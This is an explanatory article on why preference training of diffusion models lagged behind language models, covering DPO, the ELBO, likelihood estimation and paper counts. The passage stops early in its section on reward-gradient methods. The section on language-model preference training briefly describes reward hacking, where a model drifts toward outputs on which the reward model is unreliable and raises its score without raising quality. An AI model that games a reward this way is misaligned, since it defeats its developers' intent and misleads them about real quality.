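# Why preference alignment of diffusion models lagged behind language models

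## Diffusion models, preference training and the size of the lag

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images, video, sound or text by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion work this way. Preference alignment is a later stage of training in which people compare or rate a generative model's outputs, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked.

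OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 tuned on human rankings, in March 2022. The earliest comparable work on image diffusion models came about a year later, and for several years afterwards researchers still described preference training for diffusion models as less developed. They usually attributed the delay to the way diffusion models generate images.

### How a diffusion model learns, and how it generates

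Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe on which most later image models build. It starts with a fixed rule for ruining images, the forward process, which adds a little Gaussian noise at each of $T$ steps. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ and let the variance of the added noise, $\beta_t$, rise in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. Because many small Gaussian disturbances add up to one larger Gaussian disturbance, nobody has to run the steps one after another. A single formula jumps from the clean image $x_0$ to any noise level $t$:

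$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise, $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$. At the last step $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is about 0.006, so almost none of the picture remains.

One training update then goes as follows. The program draws an image from the dataset, a step $t$ at random and some noise $\epsilon$, and mixes them by the formula above. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the step number (and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt) and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

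$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

This loss is loosely connected to probability. Ho and colleagues derived it from the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood of the data, and then dropped the weights that the derivation gave to different noise levels. This shifted the emphasis of training from nearly clean images to harder, noisier ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the change improved the FID score (a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17, while the likelihood bound got slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension. The field accepted this trade-off, and *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) still treats the simplified loss as the standard one.

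Many newer image generators are flow matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models and have an equally simple loss. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes training as blending an image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and having the network predict the velocity from image to noise, $x_1 - x_0$.

Generation runs in the opposite direction. The sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats one operation for $t = T, \dots, 1$:

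$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Each step subtracts a share of the predicted noise and rescales the result. Every step except the last then adds a small amount of new noise $z$. This learned chain of steps is the reverse process, and the sequence of noisy versions from $x_T$ to $x_0$ is a trajectory. The original design needs a thousand passes through the network to generate one image. Later samplers need far fewer, but in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) still name slow iterative sampling as the drawback of the approach, compared with generators that produce an output in a single pass.

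A training update therefore uses one random step of one image and never produces a finished picture, whereas sampling runs every step. This works for pre-training because the forward formula gives the correct answer at every noise level. Human raters, however, judge only finished images, so preference training needs a way to work out what a rating of the finished image implies for the network's prediction at an intermediate step, such as step 640.

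### How language models learn from preferences

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), known as the InstructGPT paper, set out the form of preference training that others copied. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts, in a step called supervised fine-tuning.

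Next the contractors ranked outputs. For each of some 33,000 prompts they put between four and nine of the model's answers in order, and a ranking of nine answers breaks down into 36 preference pairs, each consisting of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. To turn pairs into scores, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model $r$, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

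$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training the reward model means minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every answer's score for a given prompt doesn't change it.

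In the last stage the language model $\pi_\theta$ writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the scores up. The objective contains a brake:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (It is unrelated to the noise variances above, which are also written $\beta$ by convention.) Without the penalty, the model drifts towards outputs on which the reward model is unreliable, and the score rises while quality stalls or falls, a problem known as reward hacking.

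Ouyang and colleagues optimized the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that makes sampled choices more likely in proportion to the reward that followed and limits the size of each update. The reward model scored each complete response once, regardless of length. The method became famous because labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, labelers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time.

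The procedure is also cumbersome. It involves several networks, and the model has to generate text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip most of it. Their starting point is that the KL-penalized objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

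The ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-reward answers. The normalizer $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer, which nobody can afford to compute. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all. Its building block is the log-likelihood ratio of an answer, which compares the answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model:

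$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss rewards the model for raising this ratio more for the preferred answer than for the rejected one:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

When training starts, the trained model equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the implied chance of picking the preferred answer is 50%. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training makes the preferred answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, while the rejected answer's probability stays the same. The bracket becomes $0.1 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.23$ and the implied chance rises to 56%. The gradient gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can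 make the language model degenerate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a fixed set of preference pairs and, for each pair, the log-likelihood of both answers under the trained model and under the reference model. These four numbers can be computed exactly for a language model but not for a diffusion model. Much of the argument about the lag depends on this difference.

### When the diffusion versions arrived

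Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, openly modelled their work on the procedure used for language models. They used Stable Diffusion v1.5 to generate about 27,500 images from 2,700 prompts that specified a colour, a number of objects, a background or some combination of these. Raters marked each image good or bad, and 70% of images passed for colour prompts but only 34% for counting prompts. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with a loss that gave more weight to images with higher rewards. They added a second loss term on pre-training images to preserve picture quality. In human evaluation, the match between image and prompt improved by up to 47%, though image fidelity fell slightly.

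They expected reinforcement learning to give better models but did not use it because, they said, it "usually requires extensive hyperparameter tuning and engineering". This reason concerns labour, which language-model teams had also faced, and does not involve denoising steps or likelihoods.

Reinforcement learning followed three months later, when *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). DDPO treats each denoising step as a decision and applies a policy gradient to the chain of steps. Black and colleagues credit Fan and Lee with an earlier policy gradient method for diffusion models, but its reward came from a network that scored how closely samples resembled the training data, not from preferences. They also note a concurrent method, DPOK, that used a preference-based reward.

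DPO reached diffusion models faster. Rafailov and colleagues posted it in May 2023 and already suggested using it to train generative models for other kinds of data. Wallace and colleagues published Diffusion-DPO that November, the same month that a second adaptation, D3PO, appeared. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a language-model method from February 2024, learns from single outputs marked desirable or undesirable. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applied it to image generation only two months later.

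The last pair concerns group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This reinforcement learning method samples a group of outputs for one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a separate network to predict rewards. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) credits GRPO to Shao and colleagues, who published it in February 2024 with the mathematical language model DeepSeekMath, and to the later DeepSeek-R1 paper. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adapted the method to flow matching models in May 2025, which required adding randomness to a sampler that normally has none.

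| Language-model method | Date | Diffusion or flow counterpart | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, reward model and fine-tuning | March 2022 | Reward-weighted tuning, Lee and colleagues | February 2023 | 11 months |
| InstructGPT, policy gradient | March 2022 | DDPO, Black and colleagues | May 2023 | 14 months |
| DPO | May 2023 | Diffusion-DPO | November 2023 | 6 months |
| KTO | February 2024 | Diffusion-KTO | April 2024 | 2 months |
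| GRPO | February 2024 | *Flow-GRPO* | May 2025 | 15 months |

By these dates, the lag in ideas was modest, roughly two to fifteen months, and it did not shrink steadily. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset were adapted to diffusion models quickly, while reinforcement learning methods took more than a year, which would fit the view that long chains are the difficulty. Five pairs are thin evidence for that, though, and the GRPO gap depends heavily on the start date chosen. GRPO became widely known with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, four months before Flow-GRPO.

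The count could also start earlier than InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues followed a procedure that Ziegler and colleagues had applied to language models in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues had used for summarization in 2020. Counted from 2019, image models were more than three years behind. But for part of that time there was little to align, which explains a fair part of the delay. In June 2020, Ho and colleagues knew of no earlier demonstration that diffusion models could produce high-quality samples, and the Stable Diffusion model that Lee and colleagues tuned dates from 2022.

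A first paper also doesn't mean that a practice is mature. In March 2025, almost two years after DDPO, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *InPO* that fitting image outputs to user preferences was still at an early stage, in contrast to the notable progress of language models. Publication dates can't show how accurate that description was, but counts of papers give slightly better evidence.

### What the paper counts show

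*Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), compares the number of papers on language models and diffusion models. In the January 2026 version, diffusion models account for 10.6% of all these papers but 6.5% of those on alignment.

Diffusion models were the subject of 6.5% of the alignment papers, or roughly one for every fourteen on language models. But they were also the subject of only 10.6% of all papers in the pool, which had more than eight language-model papers for every diffusion paper. Dividing the shares, $6.5/10.6 \approx 0.61$, gives the rate at which diffusion papers dealt with alignment relative to the average paper in the pool. Relative to language-model papers alone, the rate is $(6.5/10.6)\,/\,(93.5/89.4) \approx 0.59$. A diffusion paper was therefore about 0.6 times as likely as a language-model paper to concern alignment. The smaller size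 of the diffusion field accounts for most of the fourteenfold gap, but a real shortfall, by a factor of about 1.7, remains.

In the survey's earlier count, from September 2024, Liu and colleagues found 21,500 papers on language models, 1,070 of them about alignment, and 6,460 on diffusion models, 85 of them about alignment. About 5.0% of the language-model papers dealt with alignment, against 1.3% of the diffusion papers, so a diffusion paper was about a quarter as likely to do so. If the two counts are comparable, the relative neglect of alignment in diffusion research more than halved over the next sixteen months. The diffusion share of alignment papers still slipped from 7.4% to 6.5%, because language-model research grew so much faster.

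The 2024 and 2026 figures may not be comparable. The footnote to the 2026 figures gives the source, Google Scholar, and the date, January 15, but not the search terms. The 2024 footnote lists "diffusion model" or "stable diffusion" for diffusion papers and "LLM" or "large language model" for language-model papers, each combined with "preference optimization" or "alignment" for the narrower count. It does not specify whether the search covered titles or full texts. A title search would miss the DDPO paper, one of the founding works, because its title contains neither "alignment" nor "preference optimization". A full-text search would count many diffusion papers as language-model papers too, because papers that adapt language-model methods mention language models.

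The keyword "alignment" is also ambiguous. In image generation it very often means that a picture matches its prompt, which researchers can improve without preference data, and this inflates the diffusion count. Language-model papers use the word loosely too. The 0.6 is therefore a rough estimate. It is precise enough to rule out the idea that diffusion researchers ignored alignment, but not to show whether the remaining shortfall is a third or a half.

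### The usual explanations

Three technical reasons recur in the literature. Lu and colleagues summarize them in their abstract, where they attribute low training efficiency and poor image quality to the long chain of steps and the intractable reverse process.

One explanation for the lag is that denoising takes many steps, and a single reward at the end gives too little guidance about which of them to change. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a reward model scores only the final image. *RL for Consistency Models* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning experiments commonly use 50 or more denoising steps, and attributes the difficulty to the long horizon and the sparse reward. But language models also receive one reward for a long string of words, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason why the problem is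 worse in denoising.

The probability that a diffusion model generates a given image cannot be computed exactly. DPO uses log-likelihoods, and *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) says that extending it to diffusion models is nontrivial because these are unavailable. Black and colleagues make the same point about many conventional reinforcement learning algorithms. If this is the main obstacle, methods that need no likelihood should perform noticeably better than methods that rely on an approximate one.

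Preference training of diffusion models is inefficient. Liu and colleagues consider it impractical for large models to compute and store an intermediate image for every step. Lu and colleagues describe the inefficiency as a consequence of the long chain of steps and the intractable reverse process. If they are right, a method that shortens the chain or avoids computing the likelihood should also make training more efficient. If training remains inefficient even then, the computation and memory it requires are a separate obstacle.

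## Scoring one answer in a language model and in a diffusion model

Computing each of the four log-likelihoods in the DPO loss takes one pass through the network for a language model, but nobody can compute them exactly for a diffusion model with the usual noisy sampler. Scoring one answer and one image by hand shows why.

### A 500-token answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it turns the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token, and the sampler picks one. By the chain rule of probability, the log-likelihood of a 500-token answer $y$ is a sum of 500 terms:

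$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{500} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

A language model needs 500 sequential passes to write a 500-token answer, because it can't choose token 301 before token 300. Scoring a finished answer is much faster, because the tokens are already known and the network can compute all 500 distributions in one parallel pass. The program then looks up the probability of the token at each position and adds the logarithms. If every token had probability 0.5, the total would be $500 \times (-0.693) \approx -347$. The calculation involves no approximation or random draws.

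The comparison with language models weakens the explanation that alignment lagged because denoising chains are long. A model that writes 500 tokens makes 500 random choices in a row, ten times as many as there are steps in a 50-step denoising run. This length makes it hard to tell which choices earned a reward, in both text and images, but it doesn't prevent computing the probability of the text. The text records every choice, so only one sequence of choices could have produced it, and the text has the same probability as that sequence.

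The probability of a language model's answer is easy to compute only when all the text the model generated is available. If a model reasons in writing before it answers and only the answer is kept, the answer's probability is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are far too many to add up. A developer who trains the model on its own samples avoids this problem by keeping the reasoning and scoring the whole text.

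### An image without its trajectory

A picture in a preference dataset resembles the answer whose reasoning is lost. The finished image $x_0$ contains none of the noisy versions $x_1,\dots,x_T$ that led to it, and infinitely many trajectories could have done so. The density of one complete trajectory, given a prompt $c$, is a simple product:

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$$

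The density of the image alone is the integral of this product over everything that the image doesn't show:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\; dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. With the original thousand steps, the integral is over about three million dimensions.

One could estimate the likelihood of a target image by running the sampler many times from pure noise down to $x_1$, computing the density that the last step assigns to the target in each run, and averaging the results. This estimate is correct on average but useless in practice, because nearly every run leads to a different image. The last step removes only a trace of noise, so in those runs it assigns the target a density of practically zero. The average therefore depends on the few runs that come close to the target, which are so rare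 that sampling almost never produces one.

### What is intractable in the reverse process

Lu and colleagues blame an "intractable reverse process", a phrase that could refer to several different quantities. A single reverse step is easy to score. It is a Gaussian whose mean $\mu_\theta$ comes from the network and whose variance $\sigma_t^2$ is fixed, so for an image with $D$ numbers

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} - \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2)$$

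Computing the exact likelihood of the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ takes one pass if both are known. With a saved trajectory, a program can score all $T$ steps in parallel, because no step has to wait for another. Reinforcement learning methods do this, and Black and colleagues present it as a way to use exact likelihoods for the steps instead of an approximate one for the image. Exact scoring is therefore possible for images that the model has just generated, but it takes $T$ passes where a language model needs one.

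The marginal density $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$ is the integral above, and it really is intractable. It is also the number that DPO asks for.

The model's posterior over trajectories, $p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)$, is intractable too. It describes which noisy versions the model probably passed through, given that it ended at $x_0$. A developer who has only a rated image needs it to work out which denoising steps to change. Lai and colleagues note that it generally has no closed form and is costly to sample, because the ordinary sampler starts from noise with no constraint on where it ends. Bayes' rule ties it to the marginal:

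$$p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c) = \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}$$

The numerator is the product that is easy to compute, so knowing the posterior density of even one trajectory would be enough to recover the marginal. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset usually replace this posterior with the forward process, starting from the rated image. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) makes this substitution explicitly, and Diffusion-DPO also relies on it.

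Textbooks also call the ideal reverse step, which would exactly undo the forward process, "intractable" because it depends on the unknown distribution of all real images. But once the clean image is given, the step becomes a Gaussian with a known formula, which diffusion training uses as its target. This problem was solved by 2020, so it can't explain why preference training came late.

### The evidence lower bound

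The forward process also provides the usual substitute for the marginal. Write $q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$ for the distribution of noisy versions that it produces from $x_0$, and leave out the prompt for brevity. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral turns it into an average over forward trajectories:

$$\log p_\theta(x_0) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right] = \mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0)$$

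The trajectories now start from the target image, so none of them leads to the wrong picture. The inequality is Jensen's: the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Replacing $p_\theta(x_{0:T})$ by $p_\theta(x_0)\,p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$ shows exactly how much the bound loses:

$$\log p_\theta(x_0) = \mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) + G_\theta(x_0), \qquad G_\theta(x_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)$$

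The gap $G_\theta$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the forward process matches the model's own posterior, which nobody can compute.

The bound is useful because it splits into separate steps:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x_0\mid x_1)] - \sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbb{E}_q\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_T\mid x_0)\,\|\,p(x_T)\big)$$

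The last term has no trainable parameters. Each term of the sum compares two Gaussians, and when their variances are equal it reduces to a weighted squared error in the predicted noise. This is the usual training loss with its weights restored. Computing the whole sum takes one pass per step. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at hundreds to thousands of passes for one likelihood. Training programs usually draw one step at random and scale up its term, which takes one pass and gives a noisy estimate of the bound.

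For pre-training, a lower bound is good enough, since pushing it up raises the floor under the likelihood. Preference training needs the log-likelihood ratio between the trained model and the reference model, which contains two gaps:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)} = \big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0)-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\big] + \big[G_\theta(x_0)-G_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\big]$$

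Both gaps are zero or positive, but their difference can have either sign. The difference of two ELBOs may therefore lie above or below the true log-ratio, so it is not a bound on it. DPO compares two such ratios, so there are four unknown gaps.

Reward-weighted training has a related weakness. Its theory assumes a true log-likelihood, but diffusion models use the denoising loss instead. Black and colleagues conclude that the method therefore optimizes the reward only very approximately.

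Researchers disagree about how much it matters to use the ELBO in place of the likelihood. Two 2025 papers on diffusion models for text take different views. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues) objects that lowering the ELBO of a bad output doesn't guarantee a lower likelihood, because the gap between the two may widen instead. *LLaDA 1.5* treats the ELBO as an approximation with negligible bias. A model small enough to solve by hand shows how both can be right.

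### A two-step model worked by hand

Let the "image" be a single number and let the reference model have two denoising steps:

$$x_2\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad x_1\mid x_2\sim\mathcal N(0.8\,x_2,\,0.36),\qquad x_0\mid x_1\sim\mathcal N(0.8\,x_1,\,0.36)$$

Every variable has variance $0.64+0.36=1$, and neighbours have correlation 0.8. Such a chain has the same joint distribution in both directions. If the forward process is $x_1\mid x_0\sim\mathcal N(0.8\,x_0,\,0.36)$, with the same rule from $x_1$ to $x_2$, then it matches the reference model's posterior, so $G_{\mathrm{ref}}=0$ and the reference's ELBO is exact.

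Now suppose that fine-tuning changes the last 0.8 to 0.9. The variance of $x_0$ becomes $0.81+0.36=1.17$, and the true log-ratio to the reference is

$$-\tfrac12\ln 1.17 + \tfrac{x_0^2}{2}\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{1.17}\Big) \approx -0.0785+0.0726\,x_0^2$$

This gives −0.006 at $x_0=1$ and 0.212 at $x_0=2$. In the ELBO difference everything cancels except the changed step:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_1\sim\mathcal N(0.8x_0,\,0.36)}\!\left[\frac{(x_0-0.8x_1)^2-(x_0-0.9x_1)^2}{0.72}\right] \approx -0.0850+0.0711\,x_0^2$$

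The results are −0.014 at $x_0=1$ and 0.199 at $x_0=2$. The shortfall is the fine-tuned model's gap. The model's posterior for $x_1$ is now $\mathcal N(0.769\,x_0,\,0.308)$, but the forward process still draws $x_1$ from $\mathcal N(0.8\,x_0,\,0.36)$. The KL divergence between these two Gaussians equals the entire shortfall, 0.008 at $x_0=1$ and 0.013 at $x_0=2$.

If raters preferred 2 over 1, the true margin, which DPO multiplies by $\beta$, is $0.212+0.006=0.218$. The ELBO margin is 0.213, about 2% too small. If they preferred 1 over 2, the true margin is −0.218 and the ELBO margin is −0.213, which is too large. So even with an exact reference, the ELBO margin is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true margin. For a single output, the ELBO difference can also have the wrong sign. At $x_0=1.06$, fine-tuning raised the density slightly (a log-ratio of +0.003), but the ELBO difference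 is −0.005.

An error of 2% is harmless. It grows as the trained model moves away from the reference:

| Last coefficient after fine-tuning | Variance of $x_0$ | True margin, 2 preferred to 1 | ELBO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.17 | 0.218 | 0.213 |
| 1.2 | 1.80 | 0.667 | 0.533 |
| 1.5 | 2.61 | 0.925 | 0.373 |
| 1.8 | 3.60 | 1.083 | −0.267 |

In the last row the model has come to favour the preferred output much more, but the ELBO margin has the wrong sign. A gradient step on the DPO loss would then correct for a mistake that the model hasn't made. The change in that row more than triples the variance, which a method that keeps the model near its reference would not normally allow. Both positions on the ELBO are therefore defensible, because the bias can be negligible near the reference and serious far from it.

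Sampling noise is a separate problem, and in the small example it is larger than the bias. A program that can't compute the average over $x_1$ exactly would draw one value instead. At $x_0=1$, the estimate of the log-ratio then has a standard deviation of 0.134, nearly ten times the size of the −0.014 it is meant to estimate. With separate draws for the two outputs, the margin of 0.213 has a standard deviation of 0.217.

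Using the same random noise for both outputs cancels most of the error and lowers the standard deviation to 0.060, which is why Lai and colleagues recommend it. The noise also creates a bias, because the DPO loss is a curved function of the estimated margin, and the average of a curved function differs from its value at the average. *LLaDA 1.5* proves that the variance of the estimated margin limits both the error and the bias, so reducing that variance is a reasonable aim.

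### When the steps are neural networks

In a real diffusion model, each reverse step is still a Gaussian that takes one pass to score, but its mean is a complicated, nonlinear function of $x_t$. In the two-step model, the mean was a fixed multiple of $x_1$, so averaging over $x_1$ produced another Gaussian with a known variance. With a nonlinear mean, averaging gives a distribution with no closed form, and the model's posterior over trajectories is no longer Gaussian either.

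The reference model's gap was zero in the example only because the forward process was chosen to match that model. A pre-trained network reverses the forward process only imperfectly, so $G_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is positive and its size is unknown. The ELBO difference can therefore be too high or too low, even for a single output.

Errors also add up over the many numbers in an image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 of them. If an independent copy of the two-step model generates each number, and every number is 2 in the preferred image and 1 in the rejected one, the true margin is about 670 and the ELBO margin about 655. The relative error is still 2%, but the absolute error is now about 14, and the logistic function in DPO depends on absolute differences. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of 14 on a pair whose true margin was zero would move the implied chance of preferring one image from 50% to about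 80%. Real pixels are far from independent, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

### The exact route for deterministic samplers

Flow matching models, and diffusion models with a deterministic sampler, add no noise after the start. Each starting noise $x_T$ leads to one image, and running the sampler backwards from that image recovers the same $x_T$. The image therefore determines the whole trajectory, so computing its likelihood no longer requires an integral over paths.

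What remains is to account for stretching. If the sampler doubles the distance between neighbouring points on a line, it halves the density there. In continuous time, the divergence of the velocity $v_\theta$ (the sum, over all coordinates, of how fast each component of the velocity changes along its own coordinate) measures the rate of stretching. With time running from the image at 0 to noise at $T$,

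$$\log p_\theta(x_0) = \log p_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(x_t,t)\,dt$$

Ai and colleagues report that computing an accurate likelihood with a diffusion model typically takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations, and that ten or fewer give vastly inaccurate results. Generating an image takes fewer steps. The default is 40 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model that *Flow-GRPO* trains. With a language model, by contrast, scoring a text is much faster than writing it.

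The divergence itself takes a lot of computation. An exact value needs a separate derivative for each coordinate, so a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 of them at every step. *StAD* (Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The common shortcut, Hutchinson's estimator, multiplies the matrix of derivatives by a random vector on both sides. The result equals the divergence on average and needs one derivative product per random vector, but it is noisy.

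Jagwani and colleagues measured the noise on a 26-dimensional model of errors in galaxy brightness, small enough that they could also compute the exact log-likelihood. With one random vector, the estimate was off by 4.8 on average, a factor of about 120 in density. Eight vectors reduced the average error to 1.7 but took longer than the exact calculation.

On CIFAR-10, the same team needed about 980 evaluations per likelihood with one random vector. At that rate, the four likelihoods for one DPO pair would take about 3,900 evaluations, compared with four passes for a language model. Computing the reference model's likelihoods in advance would halve the number needed during training. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and these counts cover only the scoring. Training must also differentiate the scores with respect to the network's weights, and Lai and colleagues warn that gradients sent through a whole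 trajectory can vanish or explode. *FlowCPO* (2026) calls the exact calculation computationally prohibitive during training. *Scaling Categorical Flow Maps* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for a text model with 1.7 billion parameters, even with the random-vector shortcut.

The formula gives the exact density only for the deterministic sampler. A noisy sampler built on the same network has a different density unless the network is perfect, and Lai and colleagues use separate symbols for the two densities. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) points out that, in practice, both the learned network and the numerical solution are approximate.

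| What the program scores | Network cost | What it obtains |
|---|---|---|
| 500-token answer, language model | 1 parallel pass | Exact log-likelihood |
| Saved denoising trajectory | $T$ passes, which can run side by side | Exact density of the trajectory, not of the image |
| Finished image, full ELBO | Hundreds to thousands of passes (Ai and colleagues) | Lower bound, with some sampling noise |
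| Finished image, one random ELBO term | 1 pass | Very noisy estimate of the bound |
| Finished image, divergence with one random vector | About 980 evaluations on CIFAR-10, with derivative products (Jagwani and colleagues) | Noisy estimate for the deterministic sampler |

Faster methods are now appearing. Jagwani and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the divergence, which cut the number of evaluations on CIFAR-10 from 980 to 250 and the computing time by a factor of seven. The average result differed from the usual estimate by 0.025 bits per dimension, or about 53 in log-likelihood over all 3,072 dimensions. Only the part of this error that varies from image to image would affect DPO, because a constant error cancels when two images are compared.

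Ai and colleagues trained one network to predict both large jumps along the trajectory and the divergence accumulated on the way, which reduced the computation needed for a likelihood about a hundredfold. They list DPO among the methods for which likelihoods matter, though their image experiments used CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 ImageNet. Preference training would make this harder because every update changes the model's velocity, and the predicted divergence would have to change with it.

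*Flow-GRPO* adds randomness to the sampler, so each step becomes a draw from a Gaussian. If the program saves the trajectory, it can score each step with one pass through the model, without computing the divergence.

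## AlignProp and DRaFT: sending reward gradients back through the denoising steps

If the reward model is a neural network, a developer can use it to train a diffusion model without computing any likelihood. Differentiating the reward with respect to the finished image shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the reward. The common samplers are also differentiable, so backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives in a neural network, can carry this gradient back through the denoising steps to the diffusion model's weights.

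Reward gradients are easier to send back through a diffusion model than through a language model, which samples discrete tokens. A token can't change by a small amount, so the gradient can't pass directly from the text to the network. Policy gradient methods such as PPO don't need this gradient.

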